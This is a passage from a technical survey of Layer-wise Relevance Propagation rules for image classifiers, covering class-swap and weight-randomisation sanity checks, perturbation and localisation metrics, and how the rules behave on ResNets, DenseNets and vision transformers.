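Gibaru and Nyiri compute the relative entropy between a flow and the reference one neuron at a time. If the flow divides a neuron's relevance in proportions qᵢ and the reference prescribes kᵢ, the entropy is Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / kᵢ), which is zero if the proportions agree and positive otherwise. The total for the network weights each neuron's entropy by the amount of relevance that flows through the neuron. The usual backward pass computes the only conserving flow with a total of zero, because the score fixes the relevance of the output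 neuron and the reference proportions then fix what each neuron below receives, layer by layer down to the pixels.

Negative contributions require a correction. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and contributions 2 and −1, which LRP-0 passes on unchanged. If the formula used their absolute values, the LRP-0 flow would have entropy 0, but a flow of 2/3 and 1/3 would have a lower entropy, −log 3, so LRP-0 would no longer be the minimum. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore divide the absolute values by their sum to turn them into proportions. They also exclude flows whose signs at a neuron differ from the reference, unless every sign is reversed.

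The epsilon rule loses relevance, so it violates the constraint, but it satisfies the constraint if every neuron has an extra connection, with reference ε, to a node outside the image. In the two-pixel network with ε = 1, these connections take 0.5 from the output, 0.75 from h₁ and −0.33 from h₂, for a total of 0.92. The remaining 0.08 goes to the pixels.

As Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge, the theorem does not determine a canonical reference, because the minimum is zero for every valid reference. LRP-0 matches the signed contributions perfectly, and z-plus matches the positive contributions perfectly, so comparing their entropies cannot show which rule is better.

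Closeness can also be measured in different ways. Gibaru and Nyiri also define Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the amounts on individual connections instead of the proportions at each neuron. For example, a network might have one pixel, two hidden neurons that each have activation 1, and a score of 4h₁ + h₂ = 5. There are no negative contributions, so LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all send 4 units of relevance through h₁ and 1 through h₂. The Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33 and 1.67 because it also accounts for the pixel's equal contributions to the two neurons.

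Multiplying the weight into h₁ by 9 and dividing the weight out of it by 9 leaves the network's output the same but changes the Sinkhorn result. The Sinkhorn rule then sends 4.29 units through h₁, while the other rules still send 4. On VGG-16, Sinkhorn maps had a rank correlation of 0.82 with z-plus maps, even though both started from the positive contributions.

The conservation constraint is also a choice. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), Nyiri and Gibaru propose a rule that conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor, to avoid dividing by small numbers.

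*A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives a second unified account, describing the backward pass as a game between two players on an extended version of the network. Gradients and the whole alpha-beta family correspond to different equilibria of this game, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by deviating. In this account, the choice of equilibrium takes the place of the choice of reference.

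## Experiments on whether the map depends on the class and the weights

A relevance map should depend on the class it explains and on what the network learned. Researchers check this with two tests. In the class-swap test, they keep the network and the photograph but explain a different logit, for example "street sign" instead of "castle". In the weight-randomisation test, they keep the photograph and the class but replace trained weights with random ones, usually starting at the output layer and working towards the pixels, and compute a new map after each step.

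A map that barely changes in one of these tests gives no information about what the test changed. For example, if the maps for "castle" and "street sign" are the same, neither can show why the network scored "castle" higher. If randomizing the output layer doesn't change the map, the map can't show how the network turns features into class scores. A large change proves much less, because a picture of random noise would also change. Maps for related classes, such as "castle" and "church", can legitimately share some features.

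### Maps that look alike across classes

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested whether the map changes with the class being explained, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They applied the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule in all the others. For each photograph they made one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes, and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph showed a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map each highlighted both animals.

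Gu and colleagues also made relevance maps for eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using a photograph of a toyshop. The eight maps again looked nearly the same.

They blamed the ReLUs and the max-pooling layers. Relevance can reach only active neurons and the neuron with the largest activation in each pooling block, and these are the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. But this limits only where relevance can go, and the amount that reaches each neuron can still depend on the class. LRP-0 runs through the same ReLUs and pooling blocks, and its maps do change with the class. Sixt and colleagues therefore reject this explanation and attribute the problem to the z-plus rule itself.

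### Contrastive LRP

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second map, representing "not this class", from the original map. One version starts the second map from all the other classes and divides the explained score equally among them. Another starts it from the same class but reverses the sign of every weight into that class's output neuron. In both versions, the two maps start with the same total relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction. The method then sets negative differences to zero.

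Suppose the "zebra" map gives 6 units of relevance to the zebra and 5 to the elephant, and the contrast map gives 5 and 6. The differences are 1 and −1, and clipping the negative value leaves only the zebra in the final map. However, this method does not preserve conservation. The differences add up to zero before clipping, so the total of a contrastive map is no longer related to the logit.

On photographs with several objects, the contrastive maps did separate the classes. Gu and colleagues also replaced the 9 by 9 pixels around the most relevant point with average values and measured how far the score of the correct class fell, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

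| Position of the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Peak of the z-plus map | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Peak of the contrastive map, first version | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Peak of the contrastive map, second version | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The gain on VGG-16 is small. This isn't surprising, because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, so a map that highlights it regardless of class will usually mark the right place. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason so few people had noticed the problem.

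They also object that the subtraction does not remove the cause. It enlarges whatever difference between the classes remains at the pixels, and with z-plus that difference can be very small. In their example, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.0004 (L1 norm).

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses a similar method. It compares the maps of all the classes and, in each map, sets to zero the pixels that score more strongly for another class. With this change, both Gradient×Input and LRP pass the randomisation tests.

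### Why z-plus loses the starting class

The z-plus fractions are never negative and, without biases, add up to 1, so a neuron's map per unit of relevance is a weighted average of its inputs' maps. In VGG-16, the maps of the castle and church neurons are averages of the maps of the same 4,096 neurons, whose maps are in turn averages of those in the layer below. Averages of the same maps differ less than the maps themselves, and each further layer of averaging makes them more alike.

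In the smallest example, each layer has two neurons. Each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other one. The matrix of one layer is then

(0.7, 0.3; 0.3, 0.7)

and the backward pass multiplies by it once per layer. The table follows one unit of relevance that starts at the first neuron and one that starts at the second:

| Layers | Start (1, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Difference |
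|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.580, 0.420 | 0.420, 0.580 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.532, 0.468 | 0.468, 0.532 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 | 0.010 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.4. After five layers the two results differ by 1% of the total relevance, too little to tell from the picture which neuron the pass started from.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version, in which a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix as the number of matrices grows. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the starting class can change only the scale and sign of the map. Dividing each map by its maximum then removes the difference in scale.

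The theorem requires that the matrices themselves approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons share no inputs, as happens for neurons at different positions in a convolution with 1 by 1 filters. Relevance then converges to a fixed pattern at each position, but the amounts at different positions stay independent. With the usual 3 by 3 filters, neighbouring neurons share some inputs, and convergence across the whole image is slower than in fully connected layers.

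A real network also has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When half the entries were zero and the rest positive, seven multiplications were enough to make all columns of the product point in the same direction, up to rounding error.

With negative shares, convergence is still possible but no longer guaranteed, because a combination with weights 2 and −1 is not an average and can lie outside the range of the maps it combines. If each neuron in the small example passes on 2 and −1 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the two starts end after five layers at (122, −121) and (−121, 122), which are nearly the same pattern with the colours reversed.

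### Measurements with different values of alpha and beta

The theorem covers only β = 0. For the other settings, Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 200 images per network. They replaced the relevance of an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down with the same rule, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths for each rule and network.

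| Rule | Does the theorem apply? | Convergence measured |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (z-plus) | Yes | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 even with six layers |
| α = 2, β = 1 | No | Similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | No | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 | No | None |

In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position. A value near 1 means that both vectors end with nearly the same mix of features at that position, but the two maps could still spread relevance differently across the image.

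In the class-swap test, Sixt and colleagues compared the whole map for the correct class with the whole map for a random one. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The converging rules scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The result for α = 2 and β = 1 matters most in practice, because many studies chose this setting to show evidence against a class. The blue in such a map would be nearly the same for another class, even though it may look specific to the castle. On VGG-16, raising α to 5 and β to 4 preserved more of the starting vector but made the maps noisier.

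### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They ran it on Inception V3 and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They included Gradient×Input, which matches LRP-0 in suitable ReLU networks, but did not test LRP by name.

The result depended on how they compared the maps. On a photograph of a bird, the Gradient×Input map still showed the bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The trained weights therefore determined the sign of each pixel, shown as red or blue, but much of the visible outline did not depend on them.

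Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed input by random numbers instead of the gradient, and the product still looked like the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. A clear outline of an object such as a castle in an LRP-0 or small-epsilon map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the outline.

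In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. The signs in the Gradient×Input maps changed, but the digit remained visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Sixt and colleagues then applied weight randomisation to the LRP rules. On VGG-16, the maps of the converging rules still had an SSIM close to 1 with the originals even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50. With z-plus, randomising the output layer sometimes reversed all the colours, as expected when the new logit is negative, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each map with the inverted original and kept the higher similarity.

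### The objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), from the group around the inventors of LRP, replied to these results in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that several LRP variants did worse than the gradient methods under weight randomisation but clearly better when the researchers blurred the most relevant patches and measured the fall in the class score. They give two reasons for distrusting the ranking from weight randomisation.

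One is that the test rewards noise. The SSIM of two patches A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, a low similarity for LRP-0 may reflect its noise as much as its dependence on the weights.

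The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A good map should therefore leave the lake white in both cases. Strong features also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a random neuron, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%, according to their formula.

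One experiment on VGG-16 used a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and a gamma that fell from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. After everything above layer 12 was randomised, the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course still stood out in the maps, and the lake and the grass remained irrelevant. On ResNet-34, randomising one late convolution hardly changed the map. A large change would have been wrong there, because the skip connection bypassed the random weights and kept the logits before and after clearly correlated.

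Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation changes at all, but stop using it to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests and recent results

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that no trained features remain below random layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, so these methods did worse than before, while the scores of z-plus barely changed.

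This supports the complaint about noise, but the effect was modest. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If 50 copies are enough to remove most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

The second version measures how much the entropy of the histogram of a map's relevances rises when all the weights become random, without comparing the maps themselves. Of the ten methods tested, none was consistently best across four combinations of network and data set. However, a map can change completely without any rise in entropy, because shuffling all its pixels would leave the histogram unchanged.

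Researchers now use this version alongside the class-swap test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classifiers, uses both. It scores the class-swap test with SSIM, so noisy maps have an advantage there too.

A 2026 experiment shows how far the choice of measure matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports what happened on VGG-16 when its researchers randomised the last three layers. They compared Gradient×Input on the original network with the epsilon rule on their split version, which has only non-negative weights:

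| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, original network | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Epsilon rule, split network | about 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

By rank correlation, the epsilon maps did not respond to the random layers at all. By SSIM, they changed more than the Gradient×Input maps.

When all weights and activations are non-negative, the epsilon rule with a small epsilon gives the same shares as z-plus. The researchers think exploding gradients in the split network make the map insensitive to the upper layers, but repeated averaging would also produce this insensitivity. Under either explanation, the epsilon rule preserves information about the upper layers only if some contributions are negative.

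### Epsilon in the top layers

When LRP-0 or a small epsilon is used in the three fully connected layers of VGG-16, a feature's relevance can rise, fall or change sign when the explained class changes. If z-plus is applied to the 13 layers below, it therefore starts from different values for each class.

From there on, z-plus averages again, but in VGG-16 mostly within a neighbourhood. Suppose the top layers give the tower +3 and the street sign −1 when they explain "castle", and −1 and +4 when they explain "street sign". Suppose also that z-plus has converged in each region and always divides relevance 60 to 40 between two pixels:

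| Explained class | Tower pixels | Street-sign pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 1.8, 1.2 | −0.6, −0.4 |
| Street sign | −0.6, −0.4 | 2.4, 1.6 |

The colour and strength of each region depend on the class, but the ratio within a region is always 3 to 2. Such a map can show that the tower counted as evidence for "castle", but not whether the battlements mattered more for "castle" than for "church".

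Sixt and colleagues found this pattern in composites that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and either z-plus or α = 2, β = 1 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but it seemed only to rescale the same image structure by different amounts in different places. The similarity between random starting vectors stayed low through the fully connected layers and began to rise where the alpha-beta rule was first applied.

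On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve the problem of class insensitivity, even at the level of regions. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, and the average pooling before it gives every position of the last feature map the same gradient. That feature map is also only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 convolutions can mix relevance across the whole image. Zennit's EpsilonPlus preset may therefore be less sensitive to the class on a ResNet than on VGG-16.

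### The verdict for each rule

The finding of Sixt and colleagues still holds for a uniform z-plus rule. Noise in the similarity measure can make a method look too sensitive, but it cannot raise the similarity of two maps to 1. Features that survive in the lower layers explain some of the similarity after randomisation, but not why z-plus maps stay the same when composite maps from the same network, with the same lower layers, change. The objection about half-random networks does not apply to the class-swap test or the test with random starting vectors, because both leave all the weights in place.

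A z-plus map can still help show which parts of a photograph the network picks up. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a similar interpretation of modified backward passes in general, in which the maps represent the input information that the network used and do not score the inputs.

The same conclusion holds for α = 2 and β = 1 on the networks tested, though this was measured rather than derived from the theorem. For LRP-0 and for LRP-ε with a small epsilon, the signs change with both the class and the weights. The tests cannot show how much of that change is informative and how much is noise.

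Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and their theorem does not cover it at any finite gamma if some contributions are negative. At γ = 1,000, the rule nearly matches z-plus in a ReLU network, so it should lose class information as z-plus does. At γ = 0.25, it is equivalent for the three-input neuron to α = 2.65 and β = 1.65, which lies between a setting that converged strongly on VGG-16 and one that converged less. Montavon's composite uses epsilon in nine layers above its gamma layers, so it should preserve more class information than gamma alone. The golf-course maps from a similar composite show only that some structure survives randomisation. They do not measure how much class information reaches the pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri have since measured how strongly the maps of several rules on VGG-16 depend on the class, using photographs where the right answer is easier to judge.

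## Experiments with photographs: occlusion and object location

Swapping the class or randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on them, but not whether it marks the pixels that mattered. For photographs, researchers usually check the marked pixels by altering parts of the image in order of their relevance and recording how the class score changes, or by measuring how much of the relevance lies inside the object's outline. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so both methods rely on assumptions about it.

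### Removing patches in order of relevance

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, rank small patches of a photograph by relevance and destroy them one at a time, starting with the most relevant. If the class score is f₀ at the start and fₖ after k patches, their measure for L patches is the area over the perturbation curve:

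AOPC = Σₖ (f₀ − fₖ) / (L + 1)

Here k runs from 0 to L, and the final AOPC is the average over all images. Suppose removing three patches in turn lowers the castle score from 11 to 8, then 6, then 5. The drops from the original score are 0, 3, 5 and 6, and their average gives an AOPC of 3.5 for this image. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a high AOPC.

Gibaru and Nyiri also remove the patches in the opposite order and measure the area between the two curves. If the castle score falls only to 10.9, 10.7 and 10.4 when the least relevant patches are removed first, the average heights of the curves are 10.75 and 7.5, a difference of 3.25. A random map gives a difference of about zero because reversing its order doesn't change the curve on average.

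Both versions assume that the score falls because evidence has been removed, not because the damage itself disrupts the classification. Samek and colleagues allow any way of removing information, but in their own tests they filled patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, which makes the image unlike any natural photograph. They chose random colours to treat all regions alike and to avoid the biases of a model that fills in plausible content. Many later studies blur the patches instead. Blurring changes the image less, but it leaves colours and coarse shapes in place, so the network may still recognise a blurred lake.

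Deletion tests can mislead in practice. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes such tests on ResNet-18. With maps from the network's final layer, the first deletion step changed the predicted class for most methods, including some that located objects poorly. According to the paper, these maps have a grid-like pattern, and deleting pixels in that pattern disrupts the prediction without identifying the relevant regions.

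The test also uses only the order of the patches, so the result doesn't change if every relevance is multiplied by ten, or if most of the score is lost to epsilon or the biases. In the two-pixel network, all six rules ranked x₁ above x₂, so they would all get the same result, although one map had no blue and another was nearly half blue. In a real photograph, negative relevance matters mainly when the least relevant patches are removed first. The bluest patches are then removed at the start, and the score should rise if they really lowered it, so a rule that assigns negative relevance could do better than z-plus.

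### Relevance inside the object's outline

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, use the second kind of measure. They add up the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box and divide it by all the positive relevance in the image:

μ = R(inside) / R(total)

This ratio favours large objects, since even a uniform map puts half its relevance in a box that covers half the image. They therefore also report a weighted version, which multiplies μ by the image area divided by the box area, so that a uniform map always scores 1. If a dog's box covers 20% of the photograph and contains 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and the weighted score is 3.

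The measure assumes that the classifier bases its decision on the object. When it doesn't, an accurate map can score poorly. Samek and colleagues give the example of water behind a boat, which may be useful evidence for "boat", and they stress that a relevance map is not a segmentation mask. In the horse photographs with the copyright notice, a map that wrongly put its relevance on the horse would score better than one that correctly put it on the notice.

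Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked the assumption before relying on it. In each photograph they replaced either the object's box or everything outside it with average colours, and measured the change in the logit of the correct class. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background did, most clearly for small objects, even though the background then makes up most of the picture. So the object usually matters more than its surroundings in these data sets. The surroundings may still matter, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that neither data set is likely to be free of misleading context.

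### Uniform rules against composites

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared the rules on two networks, each with a different data set. They used VGG-16 with the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each labelled with one class, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, with about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, where several classes often appear together. For VOC they made a separate map for every class present in a photograph, about 15,000 maps in all.

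The composites use LRP-0 or a small epsilon in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Some also use the flat rule near the pixels. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the uniform rules highlighted much the same areas for both classes, and the LRP-0 map was too intricate to read. The composites separated the two animals, although VGG-16 was trained with only one label per image and so had not been taught to tell apart two animals in one picture.

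The same photograph shows how much the composite's rules for the layers nearest the pixels affect the appearance of a map. The "tiger cat" map picked out the fur pattern without the flat rule, but became a coarse blob over the cat when the flat rule was used in all the convolutional layers. The network and its prediction were the same in both cases, so the blob is not evidence that the network recognised the cat's overall shape and not its fur.

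The weighted scores for the main settings were:

| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, β = 1, flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α = 2, β = 1 in all layers | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z-plus in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Uniform map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best composite scores highest on both data sets. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning a rule's parameters. The VOC results clearly support this, since even the weakest of their four composites scored 2.48. The ImageNet results support it less strongly, because the uniform rule with α = 2 does as well as the composite with α = 1.

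They also write that composites assign negative relevance precisely to features that contradict the class. Their maps of the cat and the dog fit this description, but their scores can't confirm it. Both the numerator and the denominator include only positive relevance, so a map's score would be the same even if all its negative relevance, shown in blue, were in the wrong places.

### Why the order of the uniform rules reverses

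On VOC, LRP-0 beats both uniform alpha-beta rules. On ImageNet it comes last. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to two differences between the experiments.

One difference between the networks is depth. CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21, by the paper's count. Gradients shatter more in a deeper network, so LRP-0 scatters more of its positive relevance over the background in VGG-16.

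The number of objects also matters. Uniform alpha-beta maps tend to highlight every object, as in the maps of the zebra and the elephant. Suppose a dog and a cat each fill a fifth of a photograph, and a map puts 80% of its positive relevance on the animals. If the "dog" map marks only the dog, its weighted score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If it divides the relevance equally between the animals, the score is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. In a photograph of the dog alone, both kinds of map score 4. Insensitivity to the class can therefore halve a score on VOC without lowering it on ImageNet.

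The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the network and the photographs changed together. An earlier result gives some independent support for depth as a cause. Samek and colleagues ran their perturbation test on 5,040 ImageNet photographs with a CaffeNet-type network, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The epsilon rule did slightly better than α = 2, β = 1, even though most of these photographs show one main object. However, the epsilon was large. A value of 100 did much better than 0.01, and in further tests 1 did better than 100. The result therefore favours an epsilon rule that filters out weak neurons, and is weaker evidence about LRP-0.

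### A comparison on VGG-16 in 2026

Gibaru and Nyiri compared uniform rules on VGG-16 with both kinds of measure. For the perturbation test they blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 200 photographs from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. For location, they measured the share of absolute relevance inside the outline of the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. For class sensitivity, they took 50 more photographs and compared the maps of the two highest-scoring classes. They ignored the signs and computed the rank correlation of the pixels, which is 1 if both maps rank them identically. The version of α = 2, β = 1 in the table includes their repair for neurons with contributions of one sign:

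| Measurement | LRP-0 | z-plus | α = 2, β = 1 | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative share of pixel relevance | 50% | 0% | 20% | |
| Share of logit left to the biases | 92% | 16% | 32% | |
| Faithfulness (area between curves) | 0.053 | 0.431 | 0.431 | −0.001 |
| Relevance inside the animal | 0.736 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.577 |
| Rank correlation between classes | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

Gibaru and Nyiri did not include the gamma rule or any composite in this comparison, so it gives no direct evidence about the settings that most guides now recommend.

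The z-plus rule and the α = 2, β = 1 rule had the same faithfulness to three decimal places, with an average difference of 0.000 ± 0.003 on the same photographs. A fifth of the relevance in the α = 2, β = 1 maps is negative, but it did not improve the ranking of the patches. This fits the algebra, in which β largely fixes the amount of negative relevance. The negative (blue) pixels may still be meaningful, because the test uses only each patch's total relevance, and positive values in the patch may cancel them out.

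The same addition hurts LRP-0 much more, because its alternating signs largely cancel within a patch. The location measure uses absolute values, so a patch with +40 and −41 counts as 81 instead of −1. This helps explain why LRP-0 locates the animals clearly better than a random map but ranks patches almost at random. The animals cover 58% of the average photograph, so the random map scores 0.577. LRP-0 was also the least stable rule in the noise test.

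The last row of the table shows a drawback of the high-scoring rules. The z-plus maps for the two top classes ranked the pixels in practically the same order, as the rank-one argument predicts, and so did the maps with α = 2, β = 1. Some agreement is reasonable, because the two top classes for a photograph of a dog may both be dog breeds. But the LRP-0 maps agreed less for the same photographs and classes, even though multiplying by the pixel values also gives those maps a common structure.

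A location score also ignores where on the animal the relevance lies, so moving all the relevance from the head to the tail would not change the score. In another experiment, with 200 photographs of pets, Gibaru and Nyiri divided each animal into head and body. The head covered 21% of the typical photograph but received 51% of the pixel relevance under z-plus. Per unit of area, it received 2.5 times as much relevance as the body, and it received more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs.

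### Batch normalisation and rewritten networks

Most newer networks contain operations that the original VGG-16 lacks and that cause problems for the basic rules. One is batch normalisation, which software can merge into the preceding convolution without changing any score.

Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer can change the relevance map. Suppose the three-input neuron, with contributions 6, 3 and −7, feeds a batch normalisation that subtracts 1 and divides by 0.5. The output is (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2. The merged neuron has contributions 12, 6 and −14 and a bias of −2, so its output is also 2. If the output has relevance 2, the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns the inputs 2.67, 1.33 and −1.75 in the merged network. It assigns them 5.33, 2.67 and −4 when applied to the two operations separately, one after the other.

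In 2023 Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues measured the effect of such rewriting on four networks in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. DenseNet-121 was the hardest to rewrite. It applies batch normalisation before the ReLU and the next convolution, and each block takes input from many earlier ones, so the normalisation has no single preceding convolution to merge with. Pahde and colleagues swapped the normalisation with the ReLU, shifting the ReLU's threshold to keep the function the same, and then merged the normalisation with the convolution that follows.

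They used photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and blurred regions in order of relevance. The table gives the AOPC before and after rewriting, for a uniform z-plus rule and for two composites:

| Network | z-plus | EpsilonPlus | Composite with α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.38, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.20 |
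| DenseNet-121 | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.33 |

Rewriting made little difference on VGG-16 and none on ResNet-18, but it doubled the score of z-plus on DenseNet-121. Before rewriting, many DenseNet maps concentrated on small groups of pixels. Their low scores suggest that these simple-looking maps did not represent what the network used. On EfficientNet-B0, rewriting made the composite with α = 2 and β = 1 worse, and Pahde and colleagues consider that composite a poor choice for the network. A ranking of rules on one network can therefore depend on how the software treats batch normalisation, and it may not hold for another network.

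### Skip connections and negative activations

At a skip connection, a block's input x is added to its output F(x), and the backward pass has to divide relevance between the two. If x is 3 and F(x) is −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and LRP-0 sends 30 units to x and −29 to F(x) for each unit of relevance. The rule from *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* avoids small denominators elsewhere but still has them at skip connections.

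Negative activations can also make the z-plus rule lose relevance where two branches are added. In a ResNet, a ReLU follows the sum, so if both branches are negative, the neuron is off and has no relevance to divide. ConvNeXt-Tiny has no ReLU there. If its branches carry −2 and −1, the sum of −3 goes on to the next block and may receive relevance 4 on the backward pass. Z-plus passes relevance only to positive contributions, and since there are none, the 4 units are lost. Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus lost 45% of the logit in this way in the median photograph. In the example above, their repaired version passes 2.67 to the first branch and 1.33 to the second, so no relevance is lost.

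The rules also rank differently on this network than on VGG-16. LRP-0 had a faithfulness of 0.216, the same as the repaired z-plus rule, whereas on VGG-16 it was far behind. LRP-0 is no longer equivalent to Gradient×Input in this network, and Gradient×Input scored only 0.063. The rule that sets each neuron's alpha from its activation scored highest, at 0.249. In another test, Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% most relevant pixels and blurred the rest. ConvNeXt-Tiny still recognised 47% of the photographs with the pixels selected by the activation-based rule, and 41% with those selected by the repaired z-plus rule.

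In the input-level deletion test of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, LRP and RISE caused the steepest falls in ResNet-18's confidence. RISE estimates importance from many randomly masked copies of the photograph. These two methods also located objects best. These results support LRP in general, but they do not help to choose between epsilon and gamma because the test treats LRP as one method.

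### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each by a list of activations. In each layer, every patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches. The network computes the weights, called attention weights, from the image, so they are activations too. If a patch has a content value of 5 and an attention weight of 0.8, it contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. All the relevance of that contribution could go to the content, or some could go to the activations that determined the weight. Some methods hold the attention weights fixed and pass relevance only through the content. AttnLRP, published in 2024, also passes relevance through the computation of the weights.

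*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the paper that describes the backward pass as a game between two players, compares these methods on the transformer ViT-B/16. Its test set has 565 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The table gives the share of relevance inside the outline and the area under the score curve while the researchers replaced the most relevant 20% of the pixels, where a lower area is better:

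| Method | Inside the outline | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| α = 2, β = 1, adapted for location | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 2, ε = 0.1 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |

The gamma rule does better than the plain alpha-beta rule on both measures. AttnLRP, which uses gamma in its convolutional and linear layers, ranks the pixels slightly better still. These are among the few direct comparisons that include gamma.

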